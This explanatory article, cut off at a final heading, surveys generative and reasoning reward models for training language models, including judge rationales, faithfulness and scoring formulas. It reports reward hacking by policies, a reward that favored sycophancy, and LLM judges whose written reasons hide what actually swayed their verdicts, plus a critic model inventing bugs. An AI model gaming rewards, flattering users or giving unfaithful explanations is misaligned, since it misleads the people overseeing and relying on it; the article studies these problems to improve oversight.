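# Generative and reasoning reward models: can written reasons make a learned reward inspectable?

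## What lies between a reward that is only a number and a reward that is a rule?

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. Developers first train the language model to predict text, which makes it fluent but doesn't make it reliably do what people ask, so they then use reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a request, and the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) formally define the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected reward. The policy drifts toward whatever the reward favors, including things nobody meant to encourage, so developers have good reason to ask why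 a particular answer scored well.

A scalar reward model is a neural network that scores an answer with a single number. It can score almost anything, but it gives no reasons. A rule-based reward applies an explicit criterion, such as a matching answer or a passed test. Anyone can read the criterion, but many tasks don't have one. Generative reward models are an attempt to cover as wide a range of tasks as scalar models while making the basis for the reward readable. They are language models trained to write a rationale, meaning a critique or a chain of reasoning, and then a verdict that becomes the reward.

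### From human preferences to a training signal

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes it in three steps. First, people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work, and the reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the reward model scores answers in place of the contractors, who could not have read every answer the policy produced.

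Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for the reinforcement learning step. The policy writes a group of answers to each question. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get that answer's "advantage". Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used groups of 16. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, within limits on how far one update can move the policy. Because advantages depend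 only on comparisons within the group, they are all zero when every answer earns the same reward, and the question contributes almost no signal. *RePO* (2025) tries to repair this weakness. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that scores of 2.00 and 2.01 in a group of two produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1, so a tiny difference that nobody can explain may steer training as strongly as a large one.

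### The reward as a number

To build a scalar reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in one that outputs a single number. The training data consist of pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual way of connecting such choices to scores, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

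P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the model so that it assigns a high probability to the choices people made.

The formula contains only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. A score of 4.2 means nothing by itself, and it is not comparable with a 4.2 from another model. The InstructGPT team had to set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0. The labels are also noisy. In the InstructGPT work, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had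 learned from with about 72% accuracy.

Researchers can learn something about a scalar reward model by querying it many times. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or word fragment) to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored roughly 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on its vocabulary. Models with similar training ranked the answers very differently. The models also overvalued common tokens and gave systematically low scores to words for some identity groups. This inspection found problems that no single score would have shown, but it describes a model's general tendencies and does little to help a developer understand why one long answer beat another.

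Researchers have to experiment to find out why a scalar reward model prefers one answer to another. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a second language model to propose reasons for a scalar model's preference, then tested each reason in both directions. If the reason was "gives a concrete example", they added an example to the losing answer to see whether its score rose, and removed the example from the winning answer to see whether its score fell. Only 48% of the best explainer's reasons passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training. Some of the failures may come from clumsy rewriting, since it is hard to change only one feature of a text, but the results still suggest that a plausible reason for a scalar score needs to be tested before it is trusted.

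### The reward as a rule

A rule leaves much less to guess. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with two rules of equal weight. An accuracy rule checked the final answer to a math problem against the known solution, or ran the policy's code on test cases. A format rule checked that the policy had put its reasoning between the required markers. Anyone who doubts such a reward can read the criterion, rerun the check and get the same result. If the test cases miss a bug, a programmer can find the gap and add a case.

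A readable rule can still be narrow. An accuracy rule gives full reward to a right answer that rests on bad reasoning, because it checks only the final answer. The main limit of such rules, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), is that they typically require problems with accessible correct answers. Nobody can write down the correct answer to "help me word this condolence letter", and a rule about word count or spelling would miss nearly everything that matters in the letter.

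Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek ran into this limit with R1-Zero, which was trained with rule-based rewards alone and was strong in math and code but weak in writing and open-ended questions. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added two scalar reward models for general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They used these models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good. For the same reason, they didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

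The two DeepSeek models were also trained on different kinds of data, the helpfulness model on pairs of answers and the safety model on single answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Judging can similarly be pointwise, which means scoring one answer alone, or pairwise, which means choosing between two. The kind of training data does not determine the kind of judging. For example, an ordinary scalar reward model is trained on pairs but scores each answer separately.

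### Two answers, three rewards

Suppose a user writes, "A train leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive? Explain it so that a ten-year-old can follow." Answer A is just "16:15." Answer B is "One hour after 14:40 is 15:40. That leaves 35 minutes. The first 20 take you to 16:00, and the other 15 take you to 16:15." The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Reward | Output for A | Output for B | What a reader learns |
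|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 0.4 | 1.9 | The model puts the chance that a person prefers B at 82%. The reason is unknown. |
| Rule: the final time is 16:15 | 1 | 1 | Both times are right. The rule ignores the explanation. |
| Generative reward model | "Correct, but explains nothing." 4 out of 10 | "Correct, in small steps a child could follow." 8 out of 10 | B's lead has a stated reason: it does what the user asked. |

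The rule is the most trustworthy of the three, but it is the least useful for this request because both answers earn 1. GRPO would therefore treat them the same, and the policy would learn nothing about explaining. The scalar model correctly scores B higher than A, but B is also longer, and we can't tell from the two scores whether the model rewarded the explanation or the length. If it rewarded the length, training will produce a policy that pads its answers.

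The same doubt applies to the generative model, even though its output names the explanation and never mentions length. A judge (any language model that scores or compares answers, whether trained for it or only prompted) could favor B for its length and still write a sensible sentence about small steps. B does proceed in small steps, so the sentence would describe the answer accurately but give the wrong reason for the score.

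### What "inspectable" can mean

It helps to split the word "inspectable" into four questions:

- Can someone read the reasons? A scalar model provides none. A generative model does, though a long chain of reasoning may be more than anyone will read across thousands of answers.
- Did the reasons move the score? The judge might have given the same score whatever it wrote.
- Are they good reasons? A judge can misread an answer or praise a faulty proof.
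- Can someone act on them? A developer who spots a bad reason needs a way to change the reward.

Editing a rule changes the reward, and the same is true of editing some learned rewards. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) computed a reward as a weighted sum of scores on 89 criteria. They examined the weights and found that the reward favored sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's stated opinions. They changed the weight on sycophancy to penalize it, and the models they then trained became much less sensitive to those opinions, even on topics outside the training data. The correction worked because the weights are part of the calculation. A free-form critique has no such weights to edit, and deleting a sentence from it may not change the score. How much the text affects the reward depends on how the critique is converted into one.

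### Faithful reasons and sound reasons

The two questions that are easiest to confuse are whether the reasons moved the score and whether they are good reasons. A rationale is faithful if it identifies what moved the verdict. It is sound if it gives good reasons for the verdict, whether or not they moved it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a closely related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Soundness requires more than plausibility, since people can find a bad reason convincing.

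A judge's written reasons can be true and still leave out what decided its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six language models pairs of answers to factual questions and asked them to pick the better one and explain why. They added an invented note under each answer dating it to 1950 or 2025, then swapped the notes. The answers stayed the same, so a judge that considered only quality would not have changed its verdicts. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 percentage points toward the answer with the newer date, yet its explanations never mentioned dates. In a case where the date tipped the verdict, GPT-4o could have correctly praised the winning answer as clear and accurate without disclosing the date's influence.

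Two other judges in the experiment, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, came closer to the opposite case. Their choices shifted by 37 and 32 points, and they mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations. When the date changed the verdict and the judge gave it as the reason, the explanation was faithful but unsound, because an invented date has no bearing on an answer's quality. This failure is better for someone inspecting a reward, because a developer who reads "I chose this one because it is newer" knows what to fix, whereas the praise for clarity gives no hint that anything is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case when someone has to rely on it.

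These were older general-purpose models that the researchers had only prompted to judge, so the percentages are weak evidence about current reward models. The same study also shows that a judge can mention a cue that barely affects its choices. When the notes gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen3 mentioned it in 46% of its explanations, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. A judge could also mention a cue on one task and omit it on another. On pairs of creative stories, Gemma-3 stopped mentioning dates entirely and Qwen3 almost did, though their choices still shifted by about 30 points.

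A reader who knows the subject well enough can check whether a rationale is sound. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot check in the same way whether it is faithful to how the model reached its decision, because anyone who already knew that would not need the explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) therefore proposes testing faithfulness experimentally, by keeping the texts fixed, changing a cue that should not matter, and measuring whether the judge's decision or its explanation changes.

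## How does a written critique become a reward?

Researchers at OpenAI built the first critic models to help people judge answers, not to produce rewards. A person read each critique and made the final decision. A generative reward model works without that person, so something else has to turn the text into a number. Researchers have found several ways to do this, and some tie the number to the text much more closely than others.

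### Critics that wrote for people

People can only reward good answers if they can recognize them, and this gets harder as the answers get longer and more technical. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. The models learned by imitating critiques written by paid labelers. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game. Labelers who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone.

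The same models also answered a yes/no question about each summary: does it contain a flaw? The researchers turned the answer into a score by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the two words:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The team used this score to compare the flaws a model could detect with the flaws it could describe. They found no clear sign that critiques were catching up with the yes/no judgments as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out. This is an early warning for anyone reading a reward model's reasons, because a score and a critique from the same network can reflect different information.

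*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) moved from summaries to code, and from imitation to RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should find. Their rankings were used to train a scalar reward model, which gives a score without written reasons, and those scores were used to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that writes critiques.

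CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. For naturally occurring bugs, the usual figure is 63%. The paper's abstract describes this as a preference over human critiques, but OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, describes it as a preference over ChatGPT's critiques.

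CriticGPT also invented bugs. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real problem, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest sum of reward model score and a bonus for each passage flagged. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more false claims. The team did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but their critiques contained fewer invented ones.

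The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered its rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Part of this gap comes from selection, since the contractors with critiques reviewed only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

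OpenAI has since begun using this kind of critic in its daily work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, present automated review as a response to AI systems producing more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's reviewer examines every code change proposed inside the company and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer works much better with access to the whole codebase than with only the changed lines. Its comments still go to developers, who, unlike a policy in training, can ignore a bad one.

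### The probability of "Yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, gave one of the clearest recipes for getting a reward from text. They built verifiers, which are reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token. To get a score, the researchers showed the model a problem and a solution, asked "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and read off the probability that the next token would be "Yes":

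r_direct(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

Here x is the problem, y is the solution, I is the question about correctness, and the vertical bar means "given". The score ranges from 0 to 1, so it preserves the model's degree of confidence, which a plain "Yes" or "No" would lose. This simplest version, GenRM, writes no rationale, so its score comes with no more explanation than a scalar model's. Researchers still use such scores. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies one to each criterion in a rubric, taking the sigmoid of log P(Yes) − log P(No), which is equivalent to the formula Saunders and colleagues used.

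The second version, GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), writes a rationale first. After the instruction "Let's verify step by step", it goes through the solution line by line, and only then does it answer the question about correctness:

r_CoT(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I_CoT, v, I), where v is sampled from p(· | x, y, I_CoT)

I_CoT is the instruction and v is the rationale. Sampling means that the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a second run can produce a different rationale and a different score. A single rationale may also contain a mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore usually sampled K = 32 rationales for each solution and averaged the scores:

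r_avg(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ p(Yes | x, y, I_CoT, v_i, I), summed over i = 1 to K

The verifier has to write 32 rationales to produce one reward. The reward is the average of the resulting probabilities, so a 0.6 counts for less than a 0.99, although the paper calls this majority voting.

### Where the rationales come from

The verifier learns in the same way that language models learn to imitate example answers. For each training example, the loss is

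L_SFT = −Σ log p(next token | everything before it)

If the correct verdict is "No", that token adds 0.11 to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when the model gives it a probability of 0.1. In GenRM-CoT, the loss sums these terms over every token of an example rationale as well as the final "Yes" or "No". This trains the model to write like the examples and end with the right verdict, but the loss doesn't measure whether the verdict follows from the rationale.

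Zhang and colleagues also had the verifier practice writing correct solutions:

L_GenRM = L_SFT(verification examples) + λ × L_SFT(correct solutions)

For grade-school math they set λ to 1/4. A moderate amount of this practice made the model better at checking solutions, but too much made it worse.

The examples needed rationales, which are expensive to collect from people. For simple word puzzles, the researchers wrote a program that produced flawless ones. For math, they had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro check solutions and write rationales, and they discarded any rationale with a wrong verdict. Because a pure guess would pass this filter half the time, they also gave Gemini a reference solution, another model-written solution that had reached the right answer, and told it to use this to find mistakes. The automatic answer checker sometimes made mistakes, and some solutions reached the right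 answer by bad reasoning, so the researchers also dropped all the rationales for a solution unless more than half of their verdicts matched the checker's.

The trained verifier never receives a reference solution, but its rationales contain lines labeled "Expected Answer" because its training examples did. The verifier generates these lines itself, but a reader who didn't know how the training data were made could easily mistake them for a comparison with a known answer.

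### The word "each"

One problem in the paper shows what a rationale can add. Tim cancels his $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he saves 20% by bundling them. How much does he save by canceling cable?

The solution under review does not account for the word "each", so it calculates the bundle price as $10 × 80% = $8. Adding $10 for Netflix gives a total of $18 and a saving of $60 − $18 = $42. But the two services cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it. With Netflix, Tim pays $26, so he saves $34.

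A scalar model gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier gave it 0.0015. The verifier's rationale accepts the prices of cable and Netflix, marks the $8 bundle as incorrect, calculates $16 instead, carries the correction through to $34, and ends with "No". A reader can check this arithmetic by hand. An average of 0.0015 over 32 rationales means the scores add up to 0.048, so none of the rationales can have led to a probability of "Yes" above 5%, and the result doesn't depend on one lucky rationale.

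In another problem, the verifier showed spurious correctness, meaning that it reached the right verdict with an unsound rationale. John is 28, and he was twice Jim's age when the Digimon franchise launched 20 years ago. How old is Jim now? John was 8 then and Jim was 4, so Jim is now 24. The solution under review defines x as Jim's age at the launch, which makes John's age then 2x, but it subtracts another 20 years, writes 2x − 20 = 28, and arrives at 44. The verifier rejected the solution and correctly calculated 24, but it marked the faulty equation as correct and blamed only the last line. A filter that only compares verdicts with labels would keep this rationale, and the next verifier would learn to imitate it.

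### How much the text helped

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested their verifiers with Best-of-N, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions, and the verifier was built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%, even though the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems.

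Most of such an increase can come from having many solutions to choose from. In abstract algebra, Gemini solved 37.9% of the problems without a verifier, 50% when a scalar model picked the solution, and 53.5% when GenRM-CoT did, so writing rationales accounts for 3.5 of the 15.6 points. The benefit was clearer on MATH, where GenRM-CoT needed 5 solutions to match the scalar model's result with 32. GenRM without rationales was about as good as the scalar model or slightly better, which suggests that the text helped more than the switch to a "Yes" token did. The researchers used the verifier only to choose among finished solutions and left training a policy with it to future work.

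### A choice between two answers

A verifier checks whether an answer is correct, which doesn't suit something like a condolence letter. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) instead had a judge compare two answers and output a token naming the winner. One version of the judge chose immediately, and the other wrote a rationale first. The probability that an answer wins is either the probability of its token or its share of the votes across many sampled rationales.

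Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each single answer, though. One solution is to compare every answer with a fixed reference answer. If p is the probability that answer y beats the reference, the Bradley-Terry model gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) = log(p / (1 − p))

An 80% chance of winning gives a reward of 1.39, and a 99% chance gives 4.60. Other papers score the judge's choice differently. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a reward equal to the log-probability of the winning token, which the judge produces after an explanation. *Think-RM* (2025) includes a verdict graded from −3 to 3, with no zero, which shows both which answer the judge prefers and how strongly.

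Mahan and colleagues' preference data recorded only which answer had won, so the judge had to supply its own rationales. The researchers sampled rationales from the judge and sorted them by whether they ended in the right choice. One version, STaR-SFT, learned to imitate only the successful ones. Another, STaR-DPO, learned from pairs consisting of a successful and an unsuccessful rationale. For each rationale v and the choice it led to, training computes

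s(v, choice) = β × log( p(v, choice | x, A, B) / p_old(v, choice | x, A, B) )

where p is the probability under the judge in training, p_old is the probability under a frozen copy, and β is a constant. It then increases log sigmoid(s_right − s_wrong). This has the same form as the loss for a scalar reward model, except that the competition is between two rationales. Later teams trained judges with full reinforcement learning, but the signal here is already the same: did the verdict match the label?

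On held-out pairs from the training dataset, STaR-SFT reached 67.4%, no better than the same judge without training, while STaR-DPO reached 73.9%, about level with scalar models. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety, STaR-DPO scored 81.9% and the judge that chose without a rationale scored 78.9%. When the researchers trained on math, code and logic instead, scalar models did better on familiar data, at about 94% against 90.2% for STaR-DPO. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, STaR-DPO scored 87.2%, the judge without a rationale scored 70.8%, and the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. Written reasoning helped most on unfamiliar material, at least for an 8-billion-parameter model voting over 32 rationales.

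Mahan and colleagues also told a model which answer had won, asked it to justify the result, and trained a judge on these justifications. The judge matched STaR-DPO on familiar data but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. The researchers suspected that the justifications were too unlike what the judge would have written itself. The reasons in these training examples were written after the choice was made, so they could not have produced it.

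In one of their examples, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. A judge without special training preferred B for its detail. STaR-DPO chose A because the user had asked for two, but its rationale also lists A's mention of only two examples as a flaw. A reader can see both the good reason and the bad one, but not how much each affected the choice.

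Two years later, *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques to improve generative reward models. Its judge still writes a critique and then chooses A or B.

### A score on a scale

A judge can also write a score. *Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey of reward models, gives the example "The score of this response is 3 out of 5". A program extracts the number and uses it as the reward.

The critique may also suggest improvements, which *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists as an advantage of this kind of reward, but the program uses only the number.

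A whole number hides differences that the judge's probabilities contain. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows that two answers can get the same score even when the judge's probabilities for them differ. Suppose that for one answer the judge gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.4 and a score of 4 a probability of 0.6. For a second answer, it gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4. The most likely score is 4 in both cases, so an algorithm such as GRPO would treat the answers as equal. The expected score weights each possible score by its probability:

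E[score] = Σ s × p(s)

This gives 3.6 for the first answer and 4.4 for the second. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) and *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) both use such a weighted sum. The latter first rescales the probabilities so that only valid scores count, because some of the probability would otherwise go to punctuation and unrelated words.

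The program also has to find the token that contains the score. A rationale may contain other digits, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts", and reading the probabilities at one of those would produce a meaningless reward. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) describes a procedure that looks for the label "Score:" or, if that is missing, a digit close to the word "score" or "rating". The researchers checked 300 outputs by hand and found no mistakes.

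Writing a rationale before scoring can undo much of the benefit of an expected score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that after reasoning, judges often concentrate their probability on one score, which makes the expected score nearly the same as the most likely one. Without the reasoning, the probabilities were more spread out and the judgments were often better. This seems to conflict with the gains that Zhang and Mahan and their colleagues reported, but they had trained their judges to reason about the task, while this work studied how to prompt existing models and extract scores from them.

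### A scalar model that reads its own critique

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept the scalar reward model and gave it a critique to read. Their model has two output layers, or "heads", on the same network. The language head writes a critique v of the answer. The reward head then processes the request, the answer and the critique together and outputs a number:

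R = r(x, y, v), where v is sampled from p(· | x, y)

Training takes three steps. The model first learns to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. It then writes its own critiques of all the training answers, and these replace the originals. Finally, both heads train together on

L = −log sigmoid( r(x, y⁺, v⁺) − r(x, y⁻, v⁻) ) + λ × L_SFT(critiques)

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and v⁺ and v⁻ are their critiques. The first term is the ordinary loss for a scalar reward model with the critiques added. The second keeps the model able to write critiques.

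Models that write critiques were more accurate on RewardBench than ordinary scalar models, by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. The improvement was smaller, 1.84 and 0.89 points, when the models had to pick the best of 16 answers to difficult user requests. Llama 3.1 405B judged that second test and had also supplied the training labels and original critiques, so the test partly measures agreement with Llama. Averaging the reward over several critiques helped only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points, and mainly when the answers were one or two sentences long.

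### What else can move the score

In all of these designs, the model can still see the request and the answer when it produces the verdict, so none forces it to score the answer from the rationale alone. The designs differ in what else can affect the score and in how much of the calculation a reader can recover.

| Design | Source of the number | What can affect it besides the rationale |
|---|---|---|
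| "Yes" token without a rationale | Probability of "Yes" | Everything, since there is no rationale |
| "Yes" token after a rationale | Probability of "Yes", often averaged | The problem and the solution |
| Choice between two answers | Probability of the winning token, or votes | The request, both answers and their order |
| Written score | A number in the text | The request and the answer, until the model has written the number |
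| Expected score | Probabilities of all valid scores | The request and the answer, through probabilities that the text doesn't show |
| Scalar head that reads a critique | A separate output layer | The request and the answer, through a calculation that produces no text |

A written score is the easiest to audit, but only in the sense that anyone with the text can recover the exact reward. The reasons before the score don't determine it, since the same critique could plausibly end in "6 out of 10" or "7 out of 10". With an expected score, the number in the text can differ from the reward. In the formal mathematics system, the judge may write "4" while the training algorithm receives 3.6, so a developer who stores only the text will have the wrong reward.

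The scalar head leaves the most room for hidden influences on the reward. In an illustration by Ankner and colleagues, the head outputs 0.379 for an answer that is correct but incomplete, according to the critique. A reader can't tell from the critique why the reward is 0.379 rather than 0.2 or 0.6.

Still, the head does appear to use the critiques. Ankner and colleagues trained another version on the larger model's critiques without replacing them with the reward model's own. In use, this version had to read its own critiques, which differed from those it was trained on, and its accuracy on RewardBench was 5.60 points lower for the smaller reward model and 3.03 points lower for the larger reward model. This drop would be hard to explain if the head ignored the text. But the head could be responding to the errors that a critique identifies, or to the critique's length or tone, and someone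 reading the critique could not tell which.

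## How are reward models trained to reason, and what does reasoning add?

Mahan and colleagues trained their judge to favor its own successful rationales over its unsuccessful ones. In 2025, several teams trained judges with full reinforcement learning, treating the judge as a policy. The judge reasons at length before its verdict, and a program rewards it if the verdict is right. Researchers call these judges reasoning reward models.

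### Rewarding the judge

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, give the recipe in a simple form. The training data are pairs of answers with a label saying which one is better. The judge reads the request x and both answers, then writes a text j that ends in a verdict. A program extracts the verdict and computes

R(x, j) = 1 if the verdict matches the label, −1 otherwise

Training maximizes

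average R(x, j) − β × KL(judge ‖ starting judge)

The KL term measures how far the judge's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that their judge's performance collapsed on some kinds of test questions when β was too small.

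Reasoning reward models are usually trained with GRPO. Chen and colleagues sampled seven outputs for each pair of answers. If five outputs end in the right verdict and two in the wrong one, each right output has an advantage of +0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. That advantage applies to every token in the output, including the rationale. If one of the five right verdicts follows a rationale that misdescribes both answers, training reinforces that rationale as strongly as the other four. Because the label covers only the verdict, this outcome-only training can reward spurious correctness, where the verdict is right but the rationale is faulty.

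### What the judges write

The teams imposed different amounts of structure on the reasoning. Liu and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, imposed quite a lot. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes "principles", which are criteria for the request at hand, often with percentage weights. It then critiques each answer and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. It can score one answer or several at once. When it scores several, it earns the reward only if the best answer gets the highest score, with no tie.

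An early experiment suggested that the quality of the principles matters. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, Gemma 2 27B was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o that had led to correct scores. Selecting those GPT-4o principles required the correct labels, so the 68.0% shows how well the model can do with good principles when the answers are already known. The finished judge has to write its own principles, and leaving them out lowered its average score across four benchmarks from 69.9 to 67.5.

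RM-R1, the judge built by Chen and colleagues, starts by classifying the request as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights and uses the rubric to compare the two answers. For math, code and similar tasks, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its solution. In both cases, it ends by choosing one of the two answers.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduces RRM, a judge whose reasoning has no set form. The prompt lists general criteria such as accuracy and level of detail, and RRM writes a long chain of thought before choosing the better of two answers. To rank more than two, the researchers run a knockout tournament or compute Elo ratings, as in chess. In one training experiment, they compared each of eight answers with four randomly chosen opponents. Each answer's reward therefore depended on at least four rationales about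 different pairs, which makes it harder to explain than a single verdict.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did not prescribe the form of the reasoning either. During training, their judge learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck its conclusions. Most versions of J1 choose between two answers, but one version scores each answer separately from 0 to 10. Training rewards it if the preferred answer gets the higher score, so it learns pointwise judging from pairwise labels, as an ordinary scalar reward model does.

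Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, found that an existing reasoning judge wrote only a little about each of many criteria. Their "branch-and-rethink" judge brings back some structure by working in two turns. It first picks a few of nine named criteria and notes possible problems, then rereads both answers with those problems in mind. The judge loses 10 points for a wrong verdict and 100 for breaking the two-turn format. The first turn gives an inspector a short record of what the judge set out to check, which is easier to search across thousands of answers than free-form reasoning.

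### Where the labels and the first rationales come from

| Judge | Starting model | Examples for reinforcement learning | Rationales for judging supplied beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma 2 27B | 237,000 | 186,000, generated by DeepSeek-V2.5 |
| RM-R1 (main version) | Qwen 2.5 Instruct, 7B to 32B | 64,000 | 8,700, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 |
| RRM | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7B and 32B | About 420,000 | None |
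| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 22,000 | None |

Some of these labels come from public preference datasets and others from questions with known answers. For 180,000 of RRM's pairs, the researchers had small models answer such questions several times, then paired a right answer with a wrong one.

Whitehouse and colleagues created all their pairs artificially, from 5,000 math problems and 17,000 real user requests, most of which had no correct answer to check against. For each user request, a language model wrote a "noisy" variant and answered it, and that answer became the rejected one in the pair. In an invented example, a user asks for a toast for a retiring colleague, and the variant asks for a toast for a newly hired one. A good answer to the variant is a worse answer to the original, so the pair has a label without anyone judging it. This saves labeling work, but it mainly teaches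 the judge to notice when an answer misses what the user asked. It may teach less about choosing between two answers that are both on topic.

A label can also be easy to predict from a feature unrelated to the answer's quality. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of a widely used preference dataset, every rejected answer contained a certain formatting token and no preferred answer did. They removed that part. If they had left it in, a judge could have earned full reward on those examples by spotting the token while writing sensible paragraphs about accuracy and clarity.

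The supplied rationales also have problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the wrong verdict on about a quarter of the RM-R1 examples, so the researchers gave o3 the faulty rationales and the correct answers and had it write corrected versions. Liu and colleagues also put the right answer in the prompt for some examples, and noticed that the resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Mahan and colleagues had found a similar problem with justifications written after the fact.

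RRM learned to judge without example rationales, but its starting models had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. That imitation used 800,000 examples, according to Chen and colleagues.

### What the benchmarks measure

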